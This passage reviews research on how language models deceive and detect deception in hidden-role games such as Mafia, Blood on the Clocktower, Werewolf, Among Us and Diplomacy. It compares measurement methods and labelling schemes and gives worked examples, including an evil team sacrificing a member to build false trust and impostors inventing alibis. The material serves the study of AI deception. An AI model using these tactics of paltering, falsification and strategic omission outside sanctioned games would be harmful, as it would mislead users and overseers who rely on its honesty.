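Researchers can separate skill at misleading from skill at detecting lies by having each model lie to other models as well as to itself. Costa and Vicente did this in a four-player version of Mafia. One of the two villagers always dies on the first night, leaving the mafioso and a detective who knows who the mafioso is to compete for the other villager's vote. The software fixes everything that happens at night, so the result depends only on the discussion and the vote. The detective and the mafioso normally vote against each other, so the villager decides. If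 the villager guesses, the mafioso wins half the time.

Costa and Vicente describe the mafioso's probability of winning, *p*, with three numbers:

logit(*p*) = *v* · (*m* − *d*).

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at disclosing what it knows, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the gap between *m* and *d*. This is the simplest formula that meets three conditions: the result depends on that gap, the villager is equally likely to choose either player if their skills are equal, and the same is true if the villager does not respond to the gap.

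Suppose that a strong model has *m* = 1, *d* = 2 and *v* = 2, and a weak model has *m* = 0, *d* = 0.5 and *v* = 0.2. When the strong model plays every role, logit(*p*) is 2 · (1 − 2) = −2, so the mafioso wins 12 percent of games. The formula gives these win rates for all four pairings:

| | Strong detective and villager | Weak detective and villager |
|---|---|---|
| Strong mafioso | 12% | 52% |
| Weak mafioso | 2% | 48% |

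The strong model is the better deceiver in both columns. But an experimenter who ran only games among copies of the same model would see 12 percent for the strong model and 48 percent for the weak one, and conclude that the weak model deceives better.

Two models in the experiment followed this pattern closely. The next table shows how many of 100 games each won as the mafioso, depending on which model played both the detective and the villager.

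| Detective and villager | Grok 3 Mini as mafioso | Mistral 7B as mafioso |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 47 | 36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 49 | 30 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 8 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59 | 54 |

As the mafioso, Mistral won 54 games against copies of itself and Grok won 8. But when the two faced the same opponents, Grok always won more often. Some of these gaps could be due to chance, but Grok's total of 177 wins out of 500 is clearly higher than Mistral's 133. Grok's mafioso did badly against its own copies because Grok was also the best villager of the ten models tested, identifying the mafioso 85.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o's result in The Traitors could likewise be due more to its faithful players than to its traitors.

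With ten models, the formula needs 30 numbers to predict 1,000 combinations of players. Costa and Vicente played 100 games with each of 140 combinations, then repeatedly fitted the formula to four-fifths of these combinations and predicted the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0073, or a typical miss of 8 or 9 percentage points. Always predicting 50 percent gave an error of 0.0312, or about 18 points, but that guess is easy to beat because the mafioso won only 35 percent of games overall. The formula did worst where it predicted that the mafioso would usually win. In all 140 combinations, at least two of the three players were copies of one model, so the formula's predictions for games among three different models are untested.

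### What counts as a successful lie

Even with crossed models, *m* measures overall success as a mafioso, not just skill at lying. In one game, a Mistral detective named Charlie knew that Bob was the mafioso but never announced the investigation, saying only that Bob was a likely suspect and that more evidence was needed. Charlie also spoke about itself in the third person. The villager, Claude Sonnet 4, found this suspicious and voted Charlie out. The game counts as a success for Bob's deception, although Bob had done little except agree that one of the two must be guilty.

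The weaker detectives often failed to reveal their role. Llama 3.1 8B did not reveal it in 69.9 percent of its games as detective, so many of its opponents had no accusation to answer. GPT-5 Mini, the best detective, revealed its role in the first round 99.8 percent of the time. A model's performance as villager had little to do with its size or price. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 50.6 percent of games, no better than guessing. In one game, it voted against a detective who had told it the answer twice.

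Irrelevant details also affected trust. Players named Bob won 2.2 percentage points more often than players named Diana. More seriously, when Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with one of 12 words, the models' deception scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the original ones. A ranking of models by deception therefore describes how they behave under a particular prompt.

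### A sacrifice in Blood on the Clocktower

More recent models have played much more complicated games. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) used Blood on the Clocktower, a relative of Mafia in which every player has a special role. An evil team, whose members know one another, tries to protect its leader, the Demon, who kills a player each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Good players have abilities that give them information, but the evil team's interference or the game's own rules can make some of it wrong.

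Patel ran 386 games in which copies of one model formed the good team and copies of another formed the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. Its rating was about 430 Elo points above that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Elo converts a gap into an expected win rate,

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 0.92,

so Astra should win about 92 percent of games between the two.

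In one game, Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5 and won by giving up one of its own members:

1. The Demon, named Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be.
2. A teammate named Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse Alex. Alex was the Baron, whose power helps the evil team even after the Baron has died. The good team might also include an Undertaker, who learns the role of an executed player, and Alex pointed out that an Undertaker's report would support Harper's story.
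3. Harper made the accusation, and the good team executed Alex.
4. A good player who really was the Undertaker announced that Alex had been the Baron, and reasoned that Harper's information must be genuine.
5. Harper became the most trusted player at the table and continued killing good players at night until the evil team won.

Harper's accusation was true, so the deception was largely a palter, the use of a true statement to mislead. The important falsehood was the claim to be the Investigator, and an honest player then supplied evidence for that claim. The good team treated the accusation as something only an Investigator could have made. But the evil players also knew who was evil, and exposing Alex did them little harm because the Baron did not need to survive.

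The play also shows how the usual statistics can mislead. On the day the good team made its decisive mistake, Alex's execution would have lowered the evil team's survival score and raised the good players' score for correct votes.

### Why survival and correct votes say little

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found that such statistics hardly distinguished one model from another. It ran 31,472 games of Werewolf with eight models. Each game had two werewolves, a seer, a doctor who could protect one player a night, and four villagers. Different models could play on the same team.

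The survival rate of important roles was around 50 percent for most models. All models identified opponents with about 65 percent precision and scored close to the maximum for successful voting. But their win rates differed considerably. In ratings calculated from wins in the same games, Gemini 3 Pro Preview was 151 Elo points above GPT-5 mini.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute the uniform voting scores to conformity. Capable models tend to agree on a target during the discussion, because a player who votes differently may attract suspicion or give away private knowledge. The vote then shows what the group agreed on, which may differ from what an individual player suspects. Survival is also an imperfect measure, because sacrificing an important player is sometimes the best way for a team to win.

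In The Traitors, survival and correct votes differed greatly between models. Those differences may well be real, but they describe how copies of the same model behave as a group, so they do not show whether an individual traitor is persuasive or an individual faithful player is perceptive.

Wins are a better measure because players are trying to win, but they need adjusting for role and teammates. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate in each role. They then solved an imaginary contest in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses the role that separates the two models most. A model's rating is its average advantage across the opponents and roles chosen in the solution, so it depends mostly on the roles where skill makes a difference.

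They also estimated how a team's win rate changes when one model replaces another and the teammates stay the same. Replacing any other model with Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved the win rate in all four roles, so the model that helped a pair of werewolves most was also the best seer, doctor and villager. GPT-5 mini did poorly in every role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning fell between these two and were weak specifically as seers, perhaps because they could not share what they had learned without attracting suspicion.

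### Whether deception improves faster than detection

Two sets of results from Blood on the Clocktower suggest that deception is not improving faster than detection. If it were, stronger models should stand out mainly when they play the hidden side.

The first is a breakdown of Patel's results by side. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a summary on a web-hosting company's blog, reports that OpenAI's models led because of their play on the good team, where they were more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. On the evil team, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were almost equal.

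The second comes from an independent leaderboard, Clocktower Radio, as of May 2026. According to its *How It Works*, each match consists of two games with the same roles in the same seats, and the models swap teams between them, so each model faces the same opponents as good and as evil. The table shows some of the 25 entries.

| Model | Wins as good | Wins as evil | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 76% | 74% | 34 |
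| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 88% | 58% | 26 |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort | 78% | 52% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 42% | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 23% | 23% | 47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% | 30 |
| All entries | 60% | 40% | |

The five lowest-rated entries had an average win rate of 25 percent as good and 26 percent as evil, compared with 79 and 62 percent for the five highest-rated. The outcome of a game thus depended more on which model played good than on which played evil. In an extreme case, DeepSeek V3.2 won almost as often as the average model as evil but won fewer games as good than any other entry.

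This result is the reverse of what Curvo suggested, and it comes from a design that separates the two skills. But it measures lie detection only indirectly, because the good team also wins by using its abilities well, sharing information and agreeing on whom to execute. Stronger models may have improved mainly at those things. Most models played fewer than 80 matches, so the individual percentages are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6 may not be unusual in doing equally well on both sides.

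### Reasoning prompts and memory in Secret Hitler

Bauer (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game*, reached a much less favorable view of language models as deceivers in Secret Hitler, a game in which a liberal majority faces a hidden fascist side that tries to pass its own policies or get its leader, Hitler, into office. The models that played fascists tended to give away hidden information and could not keep up a deception over several rounds. They consistently scored below zero on a measure of a player's impact on the game, and their games were about 40 percent shorter than human players' games.

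Bauer also tried two common ways of improving a model's play: chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and an internal memory that the model maintained during the game. Neither helped, and win rates in fascist roles fell by up to 23.2 percent. A simple program with fixed rules matched the votes of expert human players 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 59.7 percent for Llama 3.1 70B.

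The newest models can carry out complex manipulation over many turns. In Patel's game, two copies of GPT-6 Astra planned a deception in private, anticipated how an opponent's ability would affect it, and benefited from it for the rest of the game. Bauer concluded that the models of the time were ineffective at such manipulation, which was a fair description of Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024.

The failure of reasoning prompts may also be specific to the models or the prompts. Clocktower Radio requires players to show that they have considered several possible "worlds", each of which assigns the hidden roles differently. It reports that this significantly improved the performance of all models, including those that already reasoned privately, but gives no figures. Listing possible worlds forces a model to check whether a claim is consistent with everything else it knows, which a general instruction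 to think first does not. This check is most obviously useful to the side that lacks information, and Bauer's largest losses were among fascists, who already know the roles.

Reasoning ability does not guarantee good play either. The Decoder reported on a Werewolf tournament in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 adapted well to new information, but the smaller o4-mini, also a reasoning model, remained rigid even when its individual arguments were good.

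Bauer's framework and measures became the basis of ParliamentBench, a benchmark that Bauer and colleagues introduced in 2026.

### Why results differ between studies

Newer results differ from older ones partly because the models have improved. Curvo and Bauer each used models from 2024, Costa and Vicente used models available in 2025, and the strongest model in Patel's tournament appeared in September 2026. According to Blanco, Astra was 580 Elo points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That gap corresponds to winning 97 percent of games. Findings about what language models can do in these games may therefore be out of date within a year.

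The rules can matter almost as much as the model. To compare rules rather than players, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues gave all eight seats to Gemini 3 Pro Preview and played 500 games under each of four sets of rules. Under the usual rules, the villagers won 73.4 percent of games, helped by a simple plan in which the seer revealed its role immediately and the doctor then protected the seer every night. Forbidding doctors to protect themselves lowered the villagers' win rate only to 72.4 percent. The researchers then fixed the order of speaking and voting and stopped eliminating anyone after a tie, which lowered the rate to 60.6 percent. The final version rotated the order and stopped doctors from protecting the same player two nights in a row, and the villagers won 56.7 percent of games.

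The werewolves' win rate had risen from 27 to 43 percent, although the model's ability to lie or detect lies had not changed. Comparing the hidden side's win rates across studies is therefore unsafe unless the games are identical. A game's complexity can even reverse a ranking, as results from 162 games of So Long Sucker, a four-player game of alliances and betrayal, suggest. *Which AI Lies Best?*, by lout332, reports that GPT-OSS 120B won 67 percent of simple games but 10 percent of complex ones.

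Two leaderboards for the same game can also disagree. Blanco reports that GPT-5.4 started out behind Claude Opus 4.6 in Patel's ranking, by about 150 points judging from each model's gap to Astra. Clocktower Radio rated GPT-5.4 higher, at 1,678 (±55) against 1,636 (±77) for Opus 4.6. Differences in the prompts are a more likely reason than reasoning effort, because GPT-5.4 did better on Clocktower Radio even though it ran there at low effort. Besides asking for several possible worlds, Clocktower Radio makes models compress their record of the game into a fixed-size memory, to imitate human players' imperfect memory.

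Weak opponents can make a ranking harder to interpret. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. One of its four games was six-player Secret Mafia. A few agents made unusually many errors, such as invalid moves, and the others could gain rating points by outlasting them. The organisers concluded that the Secret Mafia ranking might reflect how well agents survived their opponents' mistakes as much as their skill at deception or deduction. They have since released a fixed set of highly ranked agents that make few errors, so developers can test new agents against more reliable opponents.

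Many of the studies are small. For two evenly matched players, the margin of error on the win rate is about 31 percentage points after 10 games, 10 after 100 and 3 after 1,000. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rates models separately as werewolves and as villagers, which is the right way to tell the two skills apart, but each pair of its seven models played only ten matches. Patel split 386 games among all the pairings and both sides.

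Too few games can make a ranking inconsistent as well as imprecise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues looked for circles in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Such circles could occur in a game of bluffing if a style of lying fooled some opponents and not others. They found none in the full set of 31,472 games. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two circles on average, but these were most likely noise.

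## What deceivers say, and whether it is false

Wins and ratings show which models succeed in hidden roles, but a player can win by lying, by leaving things out or by letting others argue. Researchers therefore label players' statements to find out what deceivers do. Some judge each statement by its wording, some compare how the two sides talk, and some check claims against the record of the game. These methods can lead to opposite conclusions about how often language models lie.

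### How much of the talk can be false

Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how much of the talk can be checked. The model labeled 1,362 statements by people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a short version of the game. It was given every role and night action, and compared each statement with what the speaker knew at that moment. Statements counted as true if they matched that knowledge, false if they contradicted it, and neutral if they were questions, opinions or guesses. Human checkers agreed with 87.8 percent of the labels in a 5 percent sample.

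Almost all claims players made about their own roles were either true or false, but 89 percent of novices' accusations and 68 percent of experienced players' accusations were neutral. Nearly half of all the talk was not meant to persuade, and at least 90 percent of those remarks were also neutral.

This imbalance can make a poor lie detector look accurate. When Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the novices' statements without seeing the hidden roles, it labeled 74 percent correctly overall, but only 28 percent of the statements that were true or false.

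### Judging statements by their wording

Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 games of Among Us, 100 for each of 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with Llama 3.2 as every player. They used Gemini to sort statements into falsification, concealment and equivocation. Equivocation made up 91.2 percent of the statements that Gemini coded as deceptive, falsification 2.2 percent and concealment 0.7 percent. The other 6 percent were incomplete or impossible to classify.

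No type of deception predicted victory. In a regression on the number of statements of each type, an extra equivocation left the odds of winning unchanged. An extra falsification multiplied them by 0.82, but chance could easily produce that difference. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections (correlation 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to suspicion. However, longer games usually have more ejections and more talk, so game length may partly explain the correlation.

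To check the coding, two people and Gemini labelled the same 50 statements. The two people agreed on 73 percent of them, and Gemini agreed with the human labels on 86 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because one label, equivocation, is so common. If two coders each chose labels at random in the proportions that Gemini used overall, they would agree about 84 percent of the time, mostly by both choosing equivocation.

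Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. With 86 percent observed and 84 percent expected, it would be only about 0.15. The true value for the 50 statements could be higher, because they may have contained a different mix of types. The two people must also have used the labels in other proportions than Gemini did overall, or they would probably have agreed more often.

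Milkowski and Weninger report a kappa of 0.83, but it measures agreement among three runs of Gemini. It shows that Gemini applies the categories consistently, but not that it applies them correctly.

### Whether vagueness from a weak model is deception

A weak model that has lost track of the game can sound as vague as a deceiver, and Llama 3.2 is weak by current standards. Milkowski and Weninger report four categories, none of them for honest statements, and equivocation was the most common category among both crewmates and impostors. Crewmates had no role to hide, so much of their "equivocation" was probably imprecise talk.

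Milkowski and Weninger also sorted the statements by what the speaker was trying to do, and classified 98 percent as directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next." A proposal like this is neither true nor false. It may distract the others from a body in another room, but one can tell only from the circumstances, since a crewmate might make the same proposal in good faith.

Under the functional definition, vagueness would count as deception if speakers used it more when it helped them. Showing this would require a clear difference in how often impostors and crewmates are vague in similar situations. The 91.2 percent figure cannot show such a difference, because it describes the mix of labels and does not measure how often each side was vague. Milkowski and Weninger suggest that safety training discourages outright lies and leaves vagueness as the safer option. That is plausible, but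 they tested only one model and did not compare it with a version that lacked the training.

### The same categories, the opposite result

Ahn and colleagues used the same three categories of verbal deception in their own version of Among Us and found almost the reverse. The labels for impostors' speech in 192 games played by GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B divided as follows.

| | Milkowski and Weninger | Ahn and colleagues |
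|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Unclassified | 6.0% | – |

Part of the difference comes from how the two studies treat accusations. Ahn and colleagues count any accusation by an impostor against a crewmate as falsification, because the impostor knows the crewmate is innocent. One of their examples is "Maybe we should watch Jason closely", followed by the remark that Jason has been quiet. A coder who looked only at the wording could reasonably call this equivocation, and it would be neutral under Kang and colleagues' rules because it expresses a suspicion. In the training study described earlier, He and colleagues avoided the problem by counting false accusations separately from misstated facts.

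Of the 4,124 falsification labels, 1,610 are for accusing crewmates and 811 are for supporting a fellow impostor. The other 1,703 include 692 false alibis and 369 invented sightings. They still far outnumber the 368 labels for equivocation and concealment combined, so the treatment of accusations cannot fully explain why falsification is so much more common.

The prompts probably contributed too. In half of the games, the impostors' prompt included an instruction to invent a specific alibi, with "I wasn't near there" as an example of one that was too vague. The two studies also used different models, and Ahn and colleagues could give one statement several labels. Because the studies differed in all these ways, neither can establish what kind of lie language models prefer in general.

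Ahn and colleagues tested their labels more thoroughly. Two of the game's developers separately annotated recorded games and agreed with a kappa of 0.79. The LLM judge used for the remaining games, Qwen3.6-27B, reached 0.71 against the human labels. On games Qwen had played, the judge's kappa was only 0.62, although agreement between the two annotators was slightly higher, at 0.83. The choice of judge also matters, since GPT-4.1 reached only 0.55 on the first set of games.

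Two developers may agree on categories that an outsider would not use, so Ahn and colleagues gave five recorded games to a student who had not seen their list of 23 deceptive acts. The student devised 16 categories. Eight of the original acts had an exact counterpart among them, eleven had a broader or partly overlapping one, and four had none. Those four acts were rare or absent in the five games, so the result supports the list fairly well.

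### The confound between role and topic

Researchers can avoid judging individual statements by comparing everything the hidden side says with everything the majority says. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, using 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese Werewolf played by 12 language models. They labelled each statement only by its speaker's role and did not check whether it was true.

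Each game had twelve players. The wolves' side had three ordinary wolves and a wolf king, who can shoot someone when he dies. The good side had four ordinary villagers, a seer, a witch, a hunter and a guard.

A simple comparison of the two sides would confuse deception with subject matter. A seer has inspection results to report, so the good side uses more words about inspections even if nobody lies. Cui and colleagues call this the role-topic confound. To demonstrate it, they trained a simple text classifier to tell the good side's special roles from ordinary villagers. It was right 89.8 percent of the time, although neither group included wolves. A similar classifier told wolves from villagers with 88.1 percent accuracy, so a high score on this task is not evidence that a program has learned to recognise deception.

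Cui and colleagues reduced the confound by comparing only ordinary wolves, who made 1,394 statements, with ordinary villagers, who made 1,791. Some of it remains because an ordinary wolf may still pretend to be the seer, which no mafioso did in Huang and Xiao's games with a detective. Wolves also know who their teammates are and have a different goal, so they might talk differently even when everything they say is true.

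### Certainty, uncertainty and one common word

To measure style, Cui and colleagues counted words from twelve lists, such as words that express certainty, and converted the counts into scores per 100 words. Models differ in style and longer statements leave room for more variety, so the researchers fitted

score = *a* + β · *W* + λ · *L* + error,

where *a* is a baseline for the model that wrote the statement, *W* is 1 for a wolf and 0 for a villager, and *L* is the statement's length. The number β is then the difference between wolves and villagers after accounting for the other two.

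Wolves used more words of certainty (β = 0.074) and more words of uncertainty (β = 0.072) than villagers, so they did not simply sound more confident or more hesitant. They might be assertive about some subjects and cautious about others, but these averages over many statements do not show that the same wolf did both at once.

Both differences are very small. A β of 0.074 is roughly one extra word of certainty in every 1,350 words. A random statement by a wolf would have a higher certainty score than a random statement by a villager about 52 percent of the time, counting ties as half.

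A larger difference appeared in emotional language (β = 0.139), but it depended on a single word. The list of emotional words included the Chinese word *tai* ("too"), but one wolf used it in an argument about evidence, saying that two matching inspection reports were "too much of a coincidence". When Cui and colleagues removed *tai* from the list, β fell to 0.002. Removing any of the other twelve words left it between 0.134 and 0.146.

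Three people also rated 392 of the statements without knowing the speakers' roles. On a scale from 0 to 3, they gave wolves higher scores for over-explaining their innocence (by 0.42), presenting themselves as trustworthy (0.32), talking about themselves (0.26) and emotional emphasis (0.19). Scores for making confident claims on thin evidence did not clearly differ by role. The emotion ratings correlated at only 0.16 with the word counts, so the two methods were measuring largely different things.

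The raters agreed closely, but their scores do not separate the effects of lying from those of being in danger. A wolf has reason to expect an accusation and may over-explain even a true story. Innocent players under suspicion might do the same, so comparing wolves with them would be a better test.

### Guessing a speaker's side

Cui and colleagues also asked five LLM judges to identify whether single statements came from wolves or villagers. Each judge saw two examples from each side, written by the same model in other games. Half of the 480 test statements came from wolves, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The judges' accuracy ranged from 60.8 to 70.2 percent.

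The judges clearly detected some difference between the two sides' statements, but they may not have been detecting lies. A judge gets the same credit for correctly attributing a truthful remark to a wolf as for recognising a false alibi. The statements also reflect what each side knows and wants, and the test cannot show which clues the judges used.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues took 200 moments when a villager was due to speak and had six models write a statement for each, once as a villager and once as a wolf told to speak like a villager. The wolf version used 0.164 more certainty words per 100 words. This is better evidence that the instructions change the wording, because both versions responded to the same conversation. But the prompt changed both the role and the speaking goal, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. The wolf version also scored higher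 on emotional words, but that difference again disappeared without *tai*.

### Matching a claim to a player's route

Games with movement allow a more direct test. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a game like Among Us in which five crewmates and one impostor move around ten rooms. The software records every player's location at each tick, the game's unit of time. Three models that can read images, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, played 270 games in various pairings.

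Suppose that a player says in a meeting, "I started in storage and then went to the medical bay." The checking works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 turns the sentence into a structured claim that gives the player, the two rooms in order and the time referred to. It can also extract claims about sightings, activities, suspicions and other players' innocence.
2. A program without a language model converts the time reference into a range of ticks.
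3. The program looks up every room the player occupied in that range, including rooms they only passed through, and checks whether storage came before the medical bay.
4. It records a verdict. Besides true and false, a claim can name the wrong room for a real activity, or be a "near miss", such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there only briefly. If nothing in the log could settle the claim, it counts as unverifiable.

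For a claimed sighting, the program checks whether the two players could see each other. A human checker agreed with both the extraction and the verdict for 199 of 200 claims. In a separate sample of 20 statements, GPT-5.5 found 220 of the 223 claims that a person found.

The results were less stable than these checks suggest. When Yuan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to extract claims from 30 of the games, it found 71.6 claims per game instead of 60.4. The share of crewmates' claims about places and sightings that were false rose from 12.4 to 21.4 percent, and the share of impostors' claims that were false rose from 20.5 to 30.0 percent, although the players' remarks were the same. Even if a checker applies its rules without error, the rate it gives can therefore depend heavily on which remarks the model extracts as claims.

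### Telling error from deceit

Honest players made many false claims. Across all the games, 15.1 percent of crewmates' checkable claims about places and sightings contradicted the log. One crewmate reported seeing a player called Diana alive when Diana was already dead. In another game, the impostor said of a dead player, "Eve was alive there around tick 12." Both statements wrongly described a player as alive after that player had died. Yuan and colleagues count the first as a hallucination and the second as deception only because of the speakers' roles.

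This rule treats all of an impostor's mistakes as lies. Among checkable claims, 23.2 percent of crewmates' and 37.4 percent of impostors' were at least partly wrong. If impostors make honest mistakes as often as crewmates, such mistakes would account for about three-fifths of the impostors' wrong claims. This estimate is rough because each game had only one impostor, which made few claims. But the difference between the two groups' error rates is better evidence of deliberate falsehood than the impostors' rate alone.

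Yuan and colleagues describe the impostors' lies as crude because only 1.3 percent of their deceptive claims were near misses. However, only claims about duration can count as near misses. If an impostor claims to have been one room away from its true location, they count the claim as an outright falsehood, however believable the other players find it.

The method also misses deception by omission. The impostors' prompt included advice to mix real information with "strategically omitted details". If an impostor gives an accurate route but leaves out the killing along the way, the method counts the claim as true. The share of impostors' checkable claims that were false, 22.1 percent, therefore measures only falsification.

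In meetings where the impostor made a false claim, the group ejected the impostor 75.2 percent of the time. This does not show that players recognised the lie, because 69.1 percent of all ejections removed the impostor. Yuan and colleagues found that 45.0 percent of accusations had some basis in what the accuser had seen, 43.4 percent followed another player's accusation in the same meeting, and 11.5 percent fit neither description.

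### Misleading movement

Eleven of the 23 deceptive acts on Ahn and colleagues' list are physical, and they account for about 60 percent of all labels. The most common were pretending to do a task (2,194 times), following a victim before an attack (1,803) and wandering to look like an ordinary crewmate (965). These acts involve no assertions, so a study of transcripts would miss them.

Movement is even harder to interpret than speech, because walking away from a room may be deceptive or merely efficient. The LLM judge relied partly on private notes that impostors recorded alongside their actions, such as "I will fake a mission to blend in and avoid suspicion." These notes are useful evidence of purpose when the model writes them. But for attacks, escapes and wandering, the software inserted a standard sentence, from which the judge could learn which routine was running but not the model's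 reasons.

Some of the behaviour was also built into the agent, whose program makes it turn round and check for witnesses before every attack. Of the 23 acts, "witness-aware kill" correlated most strongly with winning (0.43), followed by escaping after a kill (0.41). Impostors win by killing crewmates, so these correlations would probably appear even if hiding the kill made no difference. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the acts they count as deception may simply be good play.

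Pretending to do tasks is a better example, since it has little use except to mislead. In the 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, it had almost no correlation with winning (−0.07). But in a separate comparison of models, the three most successful impostors faked tasks 12.6 times a game, and the three least successful 1.9 times. With only six models, some other difference between them could explain this.

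The successful models deceived in different ways. Gemini 3 Flash won 71 percent of its games as impostor and imitated ordinary crewmates in 40 percent of its deceptive acts. Kimi K2.5 won 67 percent, and its most common form of deception was spoken falsification, at 43 percent.

### Asking the speakers and the listeners

Researchers cannot tell from a game log whether a speaker meant to mislead. Some look for evidence of intent in an agent's private reasoning or internal activations. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) instead had each speaker in their version of Werewolf privately report whether its last statement had been deceptive and, if so, whether it had omitted, distorted or invented something or diverted attention. The other players rated their suspicion of the statement from 0 to 1.

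Werewolves labeled 56 of their 74 statements (76 percent) as deceptive. Villagers, who had no role to hide, labeled 107 of their 150 statements (71 percent) as deceptive. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers were reporting cautious omissions and hedging. If so, the question did not separate deception from ordinary discretion. It may also have led models to report more deception, because a model asked whether it withheld anything can nearly always name something.

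Listeners were little better than chance at detecting deception. When they flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker agreed about 72 percent of the time. But speakers described 69 percent of all statements as deceptive, so random flags would have been right almost as often. The listeners' suspicion had a ranking score between 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Listeners suspected the doctor, an honest player, more than any other role, with average suspicion of 61 percent, compared with 53 percent for werewolves.

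Listeners flagged omissions more often than inventions in Agarwal and colleagues' table, which contradicts their conclusion that omissions often go unnoticed while inventions attract attention. On average, 57.5 percent of listeners flagged an omission, 51.4 percent flagged a statement that the speaker considered honest, and 40.1 percent flagged an invention. There were only 28 inventions, so this pattern is uncertain.

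Other figures conflict as well. The paper's summary lists 7,320 statements and reports that werewolves deceived in 31 percent of their turns, but the results describe 324 statements and the 76 percent rate above. The conference abstract by Agarwal and colleagues gives a third total, 7,230. Collecting both sides' judgments is useful, but these numbers are too inconsistent to show how often the models deceived.

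### One alibi under every method

Suppose Fay, an impostor, kills Ivan in storage, walks to the medical bay and stands at a task station until someone finds the body. In the meeting she says, "I was in the medical bay doing a task, and I didn't really see anyone." In another game, Hugo, an honest crewmate, says exactly the same thing after doing a real task there alone. The table shows how each method would probably label the two statements.

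| Method | Fay, the impostor | Hugo, the crewmate |
|---|---|---|
| Coding the wording (Milkowski and Weninger) | Equivocation or concealment | Possibly equivocation |
| Comparing roles (Cui and colleagues) | A wolf's statement, not checked | A villager's statement, not checked |
| Comparing with the speaker's knowledge (Kang and colleagues) | False | True |
| Checking the game log (Yuan and colleagues) | True | True |
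| Judging with roles and log (Ahn and colleagues) | Falsification, plus a faked task | No label |
| Asking the speaker (Agarwal and colleagues) | Deceptive | Deceptive |

Fay's first claim passes the check against the log because she was in the medical bay. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the program counts an impostor's pretended tasks as performed, so her second claim would pass too. Her remark about seeing nobody is false, since she saw Ivan, but it fits none of the five types of claim the program checks. Kang and colleagues' method would catch it because the labelling model has information about what Fay did. Hugo's label in the last row reflects how often villagers described their own statements as deceptive.

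Small differences would change the labels again. If Fay had said she was in the medical bay "the whole time", the log check would classify her claim as a near miss. If Hugo had confused the medical bay with the room next door, his claim would count as a hallucination, while the same mistake by Fay would count as deception.

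## Diplomacy: comparing private promises with later moves

Diplomacy players talk mostly about what they will do next, so checking their claims means comparing them with the orders they give afterwards, whereas a log of positions can settle a claim about where a player has been.

A player wins by capturing 18 of the 34 supply centres. Each unit has a strength of 1 and each valid support from another unit adds 1, so players often need a neighbour's help. They arrange it in private messages before orders are due. Everyone reveals their secret orders at the same time, so players have to commit their own units before they know whether the neighbour has kept a promise.

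### One broken promise, several explanations

Suppose that Germany has an army in Munich, France has one in Paris, and Burgundy lies empty between them. Germany writes that it will stay out of Burgundy, and suggests that France send its army to Picardy to threaten Belgium. France agrees and orders the move. When the orders are revealed, the German army has moved into Burgundy, next to an undefended Paris.

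Germany may have planned the attack before making the promise, in which case the promise was a lie. Or it may have meant the promise, then heard from England just before the deadline that France was about to seize Burgundy. In that case Germany broke its promise but did not lie when making it. If a weak language model was playing Germany, it might also have lost track of the agreement. The orders and the messages between France and Germany are the same in all three cases. If a researcher can see England's warning, a change of mind becomes more plausible, but Germany could have already decided to attack when the warning arrived.

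Orders can also fail to reveal a lie. If Germany promises to stay out of Burgundy while planning to take it, but a sudden Russian threat keeps its army at home, it will appear to have kept its word.

Researchers therefore need evidence of what the sender intended at the time. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2020) asked human players to label the messages they sent as truthful or not, and the recipients to label how truthful they seemed. The players labelled 17,289 messages in twelve games. With software agents, an experimenter can record an agent's private plan before its public announcement, as *When Agents Lie* does in repeated economic games.

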